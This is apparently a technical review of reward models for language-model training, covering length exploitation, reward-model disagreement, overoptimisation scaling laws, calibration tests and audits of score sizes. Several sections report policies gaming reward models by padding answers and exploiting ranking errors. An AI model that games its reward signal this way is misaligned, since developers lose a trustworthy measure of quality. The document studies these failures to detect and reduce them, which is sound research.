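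Policies readily exploit flaws in a reward model. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes how NVIDIA trained a family of reasoning models, policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their reward by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. Higher RewardBench scores didn't necessarily lead to better policies.

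One remedy is to subtract a length penalty from the score. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, does this with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which scores 78.4% on RewardBench 2. The penalty can correct the order, but whether it does depends on the sizes of the scores. Suppose a padded answer scores 3 and a concise one scores 2, the padded answer is 300 words longer, and the penalty is 0.5 points per 100 words. The padded answer loses 1.5 more points and falls behind. If the scores were 6 and 4, it would still lead. The reward model ranks the answers the same way in both cases, so the developer can't set the penalty from the ranking alone.

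Reward models also tend to prefer text from the language model they were built on. *RewardBench 2* tested this by having reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Those built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu models ranked answers from their own family higher than other reward models did. The preference was slight, but a policy from the same family would benefit from it on every prompt.

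### Disagreement between retrained reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, asked how much a reward model's ranking depends on chance in training. They trained the language model T5 from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size, all with the same design and preference data.

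The 25 reward models had nearly equal accuracy on held-out test data. For the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4% on summaries and 69.2% on helpful dialogue, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

Disagreement about which of 16 answers is best could be harmless if the top few are nearly tied, so Eisenstein and colleagues checked how the other reward models scored each pick. Reward models from different pretraining runs scored it much lower than the one that had chosen it. Some drop is inevitable, because picking the highest of 16 uncertain scores favours answers whose scores are too high by luck. The drop was smaller among reward models from the same pretraining run, which suggests they share some of their errors. The gap persisted at every model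 size tested.

During reinforcement learning on the summarising task, the team repeatedly sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation between reward models fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty. The preference data had determined how the reward models ranked answers like those the raters saw, but left their ranking of the policy's new answers partly to chance.

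The team then combined five reward models, for example by taking the mean or median score, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers the score of any answer the models score differently. These combinations worked better than single reward models, particularly when the five came from different pretraining runs. Combining scores requires them to be comparable, but each reward model's zero point for a prompt is arbitrary. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small penalty that pushes the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

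Combining the scores of five reward models can't remove an error that all five share. All five gave a positive score to one long reply that didn't answer the question. Policies trained on combined scores still wrote summaries that were too long when the reward was for quality and too short when it was for factual accuracy.

### The answers that optimisation finds

A reward model can be almost perfectly accurate on random pairs and still fail at the top of its ranking. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is terrible but gets the highest possible score, and the reward model orders all other answers correctly. Only 0.2% of random pairs contain one terrible and one ordinary answer, so the model's accuracy is 99.8%. Best-of-4 returns a terrible answer 0.4% of the time, best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time, and best-of-8,192 almost always does.

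Overoptimisation occurs when stronger optimisation of a reward model's score makes the true quality worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in a simulation because human labels would have cost too much. One "gold" reward model stood in for the true reward and labelled the training data for other reward models, called proxies. The team then optimised the proxies' scores with best-of-n or reinforcement learning and tracked the gold score.

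They measured how far the answers had moved from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the standard formula for the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score followed the curve

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where α and β depend on such things as the size of the proxy. The gain is steep at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score has risen by 0.90 at n = 10, by 1.18 at n = 100 and by 1.25 at the peak, near n = 1,400. At n = 10,000 the gain is back down to 1.22. For reinforcement learning the curve is d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this second curve also fits the win rates of policies trained with DPO and similar methods, so leaving out the separate reward model doesn't prevent the decline. Adding a correction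 for length didn't prevent it either, and may have made it worse.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the proxy's scores, so errors in their sizes can't cause its decline. The proxy must be ranking worse answers above better ones, and more often near the top of its ranking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a more recent example, comparing three reward models at up to 405 answers per prompt. After normalisation, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored its own picks higher than the other two models scored theirs, but the gold model scored the Bradley-Terry picks lowest of the three sets.

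Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much training data it takes to push the peak higher. They first studied a simplified model in which the true rewards of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N). The same limit applies to noiseless comparisons and to noisy ones that follow the Bradley-Terry model. In this setting, then, the extra information about sizes that noise can supply doesn't raise the ceiling.

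Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard to label up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels and had them pick from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score that each proxy reached grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. At that rate, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would raise the score only about 30% as much as going from 600 to 300,000 did.

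The curve fits well, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 for noiseless labels. For the smallest proxy, however, plain log M fits almost as well, and slightly better when the labels are noisy. The evidence for slow growth is therefore stronger than that for the exact formula. The theory also suggests letting K grow with log M, so in best-of-n, a developer who doubles the number of comparisons can roughly double n. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested their results with human preferences or a policy that is actually trained.

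### A wrong order survives the loss of sizes

Using ranks instead of scores limits the harm from one bad score but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a reward model gives a padded, incorrect answer 50 points and three good answers 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8. If training compares each score with the average of the other three, the padded answer has an advantage of 45.1. GOPO's ranks reduce this to 2, which keeps a single prompt from dominating the update. But the padded answer still has the largest advantage, so the policy learns to pad.

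If a reward model gives the worse of two answers a higher score, monotone transformations such as converting scores to ranks, clipping them or dividing them by their standard deviation can shrink the gap but cannot reverse it. Correcting the order requires information the scores don't contain, such as a program that checks the answer, a penalty for a known bias, or new human comparisons of answers written by the trained policy.

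## Tests of which signal is usable

A developer who uses a reward model to pick the best of 16 answers needs evidence that it ranks them correctly. To treat score gaps as probabilities, the developer also needs evidence that the gaps match how often people choose each answer. Comparing two policies by their average scores requires evidence about the sizes of the gaps.

### Testing the order

A single accuracy figure doesn't show where a reward model makes its errors. Suppose a model picks the preferred answer in 62.6% of 1,000 held-out pairs. It is right on 53% of the 400 pairs with a score gap of about 0.25, little better than guessing, but on 82% of the 100 pairs with a gap of about 3. Its accuracy on all 300 pairs with gaps of 2 or more is 76%. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on real users' interactions, runs this check over a range of thresholds and finds that the gap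 reliably indicates whether the model is right. It suggests passing pairs with narrow gaps to a stronger language model or a human expert.

Accuracy also depends on how consistent the raters are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had first called one answer "much better" and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". This difference could easily be due to chance.

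The overall figure limits how accurate any reward model can appear. If a rater's two choices on the same pair are independent, a model that ranked every pair correctly would match at most 80% of her choices, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An accuracy of 75% would then be close to the maximum. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* therefore tested models only on the "much better" pairs. This makes the measurement less noisy but leaves out pairs of similar quality, which best-of-n often has to choose between.

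#### Cycles

If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits their choices. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that any method that gives each answer one number assumes that preferences form an order, so a reward model's scores can't reveal such a cycle. Developers have to look for cycles in the choices themselves. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) does this for language models acting as judges. It checks sets of three answers and varies the order in which the judge sees them, so that a bias towards the first answer doesn't distort the result.

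Some cycles, in which a rater chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, are noise. Someone who chooses at random produces a cycle in a quarter of all triples. A rater who ranks A above B above C but misreads the buttons 27% of the time produces one in about 20% of triples (0.73 × 0.27). If she judges each pair 25 times and her majority choice is used, the rate falls below 1%.

Repeating comparisons doesn't remove a cycle that comes from combining people with different preferences. Suppose a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A, although every rater is consistent. According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), no reward model can represent such preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language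 model preferences* (2026) makes a similar argument about language models, whose choices may mix several individually consistent orderings. Checking for cycles in each rater's choices as well as in the pooled ones helps to show whether a cycle comes from individual raters or from combining them.

*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) argues that most observed cycles are noise, because removing them improved results on several tasks. This is weak evidence, since removing cycles helps any method that needs a single ranking, whether or not the cycles are noise. Some cycles also don't matter for best-of-n, because one answer may beat all the others even if the rest form a cycle.

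Cycles can also test the Bradley-Terry model. If it holds, noise produces the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A exactly as often as the reverse cycle. With score gaps of 1 between A and B and between B and C, each cycle occurs in 6.4% of attempts. For the rater who misreads the buttons, the rates are 14.4% and 5.3%, so enough repeated judgements would show that her choices don't follow the model.

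#### Agreement on the policy's own answers

Held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training data, whereas the policy keeps producing new kinds of answers. A developer can test the ranking of those answers without new labels by comparing how retrained reward models rank samples from the current policy, as Eisenstein and colleagues did. For example, five answers form ten pairs. If two reward models order eight pairs the same way and two differently, their Kendall rank correlation is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6.

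It makes sense to repeat this test during training, because agreement among the reward models can fall as the policy changes. Low agreement is a good reason to distrust the ranking, but high agreement is weaker evidence for trusting it, since all the models may share an error. Finding a shared error requires fresh human comparisons of the policy's answers.

### Testing choice probabilities

The pairs used to measure accuracy by score gap can also be used to measure calibration. The model is well calibrated if the share of people who prefer the higher-scoring answer is close to the share predicted by the logistic function of the gap.

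| Score gap | Pairs | Predicted rate | Observed rate | Predicted rate if gaps are halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 400 | 56% | 53% | 53% |
| 1 | 300 | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 200 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 100 | 95% | 82% | 82% |

A reliability diagram plots the observed rates against the predicted ones. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, while this model's lie below it because the model is overconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the distance from the diagonal. It sorts the N pairs into bins by predicted rate and averages the error over the bins:

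$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{predicted}_b-\text{observed}_b\big|,$$

where n_b is the number of pairs in bin b. Here it is 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 11 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.1 × 13, or 8.8 percentage points.

Halving every score gap brings the error to about zero and leaves the accuracy at 62.6%. As far as choice rates can show, the ratios between this model's gaps were right and only the unit was wrong. If the observed rate had been 73% for gaps of both 2 and 3, no multiplier could have corrected both predictions. A developer should fit the multiplier on one set of pairs and measure the error on another. *WildReward* fits a multiplier and an added constant, and reports an ECE below 3%. For choice probabilities the constant should be zero, because two answers with equal scores should each have a 50% chance of being chosen.

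A model can have a low ECE without distinguishing better answers from worse ones. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes that a model that always predicts the average rate gets a perfect ECE. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between each predicted probability and the actual choice (1 or 0), does reveal this weakness. Predicting 50% for every pair gives a Brier score of 0.250. The model in the table scores 0.235 before its gaps are halved and 0.224 afterwards, so even the overconfident version is more useful than the constant prediction.

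The order of the answers in each pair also matters. If researchers always list the preferred answer first, the observed rate of people choosing the first answer is 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids this by including every pair in both orders, with opposite labels.

The meaning of a calibration result depends on the labels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports an ECE of 5.2% on RewardBench for its best 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 26.7% for the baseline. The test labels answers as bad, normal or good, and GPT-4o and people verified those labels. The result shows that the model's probabilities match the labels, but not that they predict how a group of raters would divide. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) extends ECE from pairs to whole rankings, partial rankings and the top few places. For best-of-n, the top place matters most because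 the developer wants to know how likely the chosen answer is to be the best one.

#### Agreement is different from importance

Perfect calibration shows only that score gaps predict how often people choose one response over another. In Whitfill and Slocum's example of the spelling mistake and the dangerous medical advice, if people choose the response without the error 99% of the time in both cases, a calibrated reward model gives both pairs a gap of 4.6. Changing either gap to reflect how much the error matters would make the model less calibrated.

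Many reward models don't predict agreement well either. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out examples from each dataset. The models' score gaps were about the same for pairs that raters disagreed about as for pairs they agreed on, even when the training data included every rater's label instead of one combined label per pair. A pair that splits raters evenly should have a gap near zero. Accuracy or calibration error averaged over all pairs could hide this problem, but calculating both separately for disputed and undisputed pairs would reveal it.

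Developers can test stated strength in a similar way. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit of the preference dataset HelpSteer3 that works as follows:

1. Take a pair with at least three judgements and set one rater's judgement aside.
2. Keep the pair only if the remaining raters all prefer the same answer.
3. Check whether the rater left out is more likely to agree with the others when they stated a stronger preference.
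4. Shuffle the strengths among pairs from the same domain to see how large a correlation chance would produce.

The audit covers 7,165 held-out judgements from 2,467 pairs. A positive correlation in such a test would mean that stated strength helps predict another person's choice, but it wouldn't show how much either person cared.

#### Choosing what to ask next

Some applications, such as active learning, need a reward model to predict choices. An active learning system picks the most informative comparisons for training the reward model, so that people have to label fewer pairs. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) does this by tracking many reward models that are plausible given the choices so far.

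Suppose the average prediction is 50% for each of two pairs. For the first pair, every plausible model predicts 50%, so the answer would not help distinguish between the models. For the second, half the models predict 95% and half predict 5%, so the answer would favour one half over the other. The expected information is 0 bits for the first pair and 0.71 bits for the second. This calculation uses the probabilities themselves, so badly calibrated score gaps could lead to asking about the wrong pairs.

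Zhou and Biyik's method updates 200 numbers that control the reward model's weights, instead of updating all the weights. They compared it with four other ways of representing uncertainty, including training five separate reward models. Each method learned from 68 comparisons between recordings of simulated robots or of movement through mazes. They compared calibration scores on only one task, where their method had the lowest ECE and the second-lowest Brier score.

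That result comes from three runs with simulated raters who followed the Bradley-Terry formula, which guaranteed that the logistic curve was correct. When the team used labels from crowd workers, no method predicted the choices well, and choosing the questions worked no better than asking random ones. The team suggests this was because the workers wanted different things.

The methods differed markedly in how well they predicted choices, but policies trained with their reward models performed about equally well. The differences between the reward models may still matter, because the policies learned from fixed recordings. Zhou and Biyik note that when the recordings show expert behaviour, the rewards can have little effect on this kind of training, and the policy mostly imitates the expert. To check for this, they also trained policies with every reward set to zero. If such a policy does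 as well as the others, the task can't be used to tell which reward model is best.

### Testing the sizes

Calibration tests the size of a gap only through choice rates. To test sizes directly, Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC), which compares the true and predicted distances between items:

$$\text{PDC}=\operatorname{Corr}\big(|u(X)-u(X')|,\;|\hat u(X)-\hat u(X')|\big).$$

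u is the true utility, û is the predicted score, and X and X′ are two items drawn at random. The absolute value bars remove the sign, so the measure ignores which item in a pair is better.

Suppose four answers A, B, C and D have true utilities of 5, 2, 1 and 0, and a reward model gives them evenly spaced scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. For the pairs AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD, the true gaps are 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 and 1, and the predicted gaps are 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 1. The squared deviations from the average sum to 13.33 for the true gaps and 3.33 for the predicted gaps, and the products of the paired deviations sum to 5.33. The PDC is therefore 5.33/√(13.33 × 3.33), or 0.80. The table gives the results for this and three other sets of scores.

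| Predicted scores for A, B, C, D | Pairs in the right order | PDC |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 2, 0 | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 6 of 6 | 0.80 |
| 5.2, 5.1, 5.0, 0 | 6 of 6 | 0.02 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5 | 0 of 6 | 1.00 |

Kaufmann and colleagues list four properties of the measure:

- **Affine invariance.** Doubling all the scores or adding a constant leaves the PDC unchanged, as the first row shows. ECE would change if the scores doubled.
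- **Distance sensitivity.** The PDC rises as the predicted gaps come closer to a straight-line function of the true ones.
- **Known baseline and scale.** It is 0 when the predicted gaps are unrelated to the true gaps and 1 when they match perfectly apart from the unit.
- **Ordinal independence.** Mistakes about which item is better don't affect it if the distances are right. The last row ranks every pair the wrong way round and still gets 1, so developers need to report accuracy as well.

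To check these properties, the team started with perfect predictions for 1,000 simulated items. Reversing the signs of the gaps left the PDC at 1, and shuffling the gap sizes among the pairs lowered it to about 0.

For a real reward model, a PDC above 0 doesn't show that the model has learned more than the order. The baseline of 0 comes from shuffling gaps pair by pair, which produces distances that no set of scores could have, because the gap from A to C no longer equals the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. In a real set of scores the gaps do add up, so the order alone gives some information about distance. The evenly spaced scores in the table contain only the ranking, and their PDC is 0.80. A better baseline would be the PDC the model gets after its scores are replaced by their ranks.

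Calculating PDC also requires the true utilities, which nobody has for human preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley-Terry model on a whole dataset and treating its scores as the true utilities when testing models trained on parts of that dataset. This can show whether a method recovers the same gaps from less data. But if the full model's gaps are distorted, for example because it pools raters with different sensitivities, a method that reproduces the distortion gets a high PDC. For language models, the test should compare scores only between answers to the same prompt, since each prompt's scores have their own zero point.

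#### Does a strength signal help?

Simulations need no proxy because the researcher chooses the utilities. Kaufmann and colleagues used simulations to test ResponseRank, their method for learning from the order of strength signals. They generated 100 datasets per condition, each with 50 training comparisons between items with 20 random attributes, and used a randomly generated neural network to set the true utilities. The simulated raters responded faster when the difference in utility between the two items was larger, and they belonged to five groups that worked at different speeds.

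Some raters made no errors, and others chose with Bradley-Terry noise. The rest followed a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up unevenly until it reaches a threshold and triggers a choice. Both kinds of noisy rater chose the worse item about 8% of the time.

| Simulated raters | Bradley-Terry training | ResponseRank | ResponseRank with shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | PDC 0.53, accuracy 77.7% | PDC 0.67, accuracy 82.1% | PDC 0.27, accuracy 69.0% |
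| Bradley-Terry noise | PDC 0.53, accuracy 76.9% | PDC 0.68, accuracy 80.8% | PDC 0.26, accuracy 67.3% |
| Drift-diffusion | PDC 0.50, accuracy 76.3% | PDC 0.56, accuracy 77.7% | PDC 0.23, accuracy 67.2% |

ResponseRank needed roughly 31 to 42 comparisons (61 to 83%) to match Bradley-Terry training on all 50. A shuffled version used the same loss and choices but randomly reassigned response times. It scored much lower, which shows that the improvement came from the information in the times, not from the form of the loss.

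The shuffled version beat guessing but performed well below ordinary training, so a useless strength signal does harm performance, though Kaufmann and colleagues describe the result as reasonable and take it as a sign of robustness. The shuffled version's PDC of about 0.25 also supports the worry about the baseline. The shuffled times carried no information about sizes, so the correlation must have come from the choices and the network.

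The method depends on comparing times only within a group. When the team pooled the five groups, the PDC for raters who made no errors fell to 0.42, below that of Bradley-Terry training. Converting times directly into gaps with the exact curve that had generated them gave a PDC of 0.70 when all groups worked at the same speed, slightly better than ResponseRank, but only 0.23 when the speeds differed.

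These experiments show that the method can use a good signal, but not that people provide one, because the simulated raters were built to respond faster to larger gaps. Shuffling is also a useful control with real data. On MultiPref, real response times did no better than a random order.

#### When an order of differences gives a scale

Suppes and Winet proved that an order of differences can determine utility up to an affine transformation, but only if the differences behave like distances on a line. Some ways of collecting the order meet part of this requirement automatically. For example, if response time measures strength, and comparison A took less time than B, and B took less time than C, then A must have taken less time than C. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that any real-valued measure has this property, so finding it in the data is not evidence about the underlying preferences.

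Whether the differences add up is a more demanding test, and four answers are enough to run it. Suppose the answers to the egg question are:

- A gives full instructions for boiling the egg.
- B is "about ten minutes".
- C recommends a microwave without mentioning the shell.
- D recommends microwaving the egg in its shell.

A rater ranks them in this order. She thinks A's lead over B is larger than C's lead over D, because C and D both worry her. She also thinks B's lead over D is larger than A's lead over C, because D is certainly dangerous and C might not be.

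Suppose one judgement is that A leads B by more than C leads D, and another is that B leads D by more than A leads C. Each sounds sensible, but no set of scores fits both. A's lead over C is A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, and B's lead over D is B's lead over C plus C's lead over D. B's lead over C is in both sums, so if A leads B by more than C leads D, then A must lead C by more than B leads D.

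One such contradiction may be a mistake, so the rater should repeat the judgements. If it persists, the developer can still use the rater's ranking of the four answers but can't justify treating her differences as distances on one scale. Passing the test doesn't prove that they are, because a few answers can't confirm the theorem's other conditions, which are that the set of items is rich enough and that no difference is infinitely large.

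### A worked audit

Tests of score size take a lot of resources, so developers should know which decisions need them. Skalse and colleagues consider data good enough for a use if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. A developer can apply this to a reward model by changing the sizes of its scores while keeping their order, then repeating each decision to see whether the result changes. This procedure is based on their theory but is not a published protocol.

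Suppose a reward model gives four answers to one prompt, W, X, Y and Z, scores of 3, 2, 1 and −4. It gives the best answer to a different prompt a score of 4. The developer uses the scores to make five decisions:

- which of the four answers to show the user
- which of two policies to release, when policy 1 writes W and Z equally often and policy 2 writes X and Y equally often
- whether GRPO training should make Y more likely, which depends on whether Y scores above the group's average
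- whether to ask a person to check the choice, which she does if the top two scores are less than 1.5 apart
- whether to keep W or the other prompt's best answer as a training example

She then repeats the decisions after four changes to the scores, each of which keeps the order of the answers to every prompt.

| Decision | Original | All scores doubled | 5 added to W, X, Y and Z | Top stretched (eʳ) | Bottom stretched (−e⁻ʳ) |
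|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to show | W | W | W | W | W |
| Policy to release | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Make Y more likely? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ask a person? | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Example to keep | Other | Other | W | Other | Other |

Choosing which answer to show the user requires only the order of the scores, because changing their sizes without changing their order never changes the answer shown. The relevant tests are those of accuracy, cycles and agreement between retrained models.

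Doubling all the scores or adding a constant to them doesn't change the choice of policy or the direction of training for Y, but stretching some gaps more than others can. Both depend on the ratios between gaps, so the developer needs evidence that the gaps match differences in value, such as prices, choices between lotteries or consistent comparisons of differences. Calibration would be enough only if she wanted the gaps to represent how often people agree.

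The decision to ask a person for help also depends on the scores' unit, because doubling the scores changes it. If the threshold of 1.5 means a predicted choice rate of 82%, calibration is the right test. The choice of which example to keep changes when only one prompt's scores shift, so it needs ratings or comparisons that hold across prompts, which tests within a single prompt can't provide.

An audit can show that a decision depends on score sizes by finding a transformation that preserves the ranking but changes the decision. Testing a few transformations can't prove that a decision never depends on the sizes. Best-of-n selection never does, because the highest score stays the highest under any transformation that preserves the ranking. Policy training is harder to audit because the developer has to repeat the run with the transformed scores, and differences between random seeds could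 look like an effect of the transformation. The developer would need several runs with each set of scores to distinguish the two.

Some score changes would reverse a decision but are too extreme to worry about. Policy 1 overtakes policy 2 only if W's score rises above 7 while the other three stay the same, which would increase W's lead over X from 1 to more than 5. The developer can therefore release policy 2 without knowing the exact gaps, provided she has good evidence that W's true lead is no more than five times the lead the model gives it. If W's score had been 6.5, its lead over X would have been 4.5, and an error of just over a tenth in that lead could have changed the decision.

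The audit should start from the original scores, before any step discards information. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an intermediate result is too ambiguous for some purpose, so is everything computed from it. For example, once a developer converts scores to ranks, no calculation on those ranks can recover how far apart the scores were.
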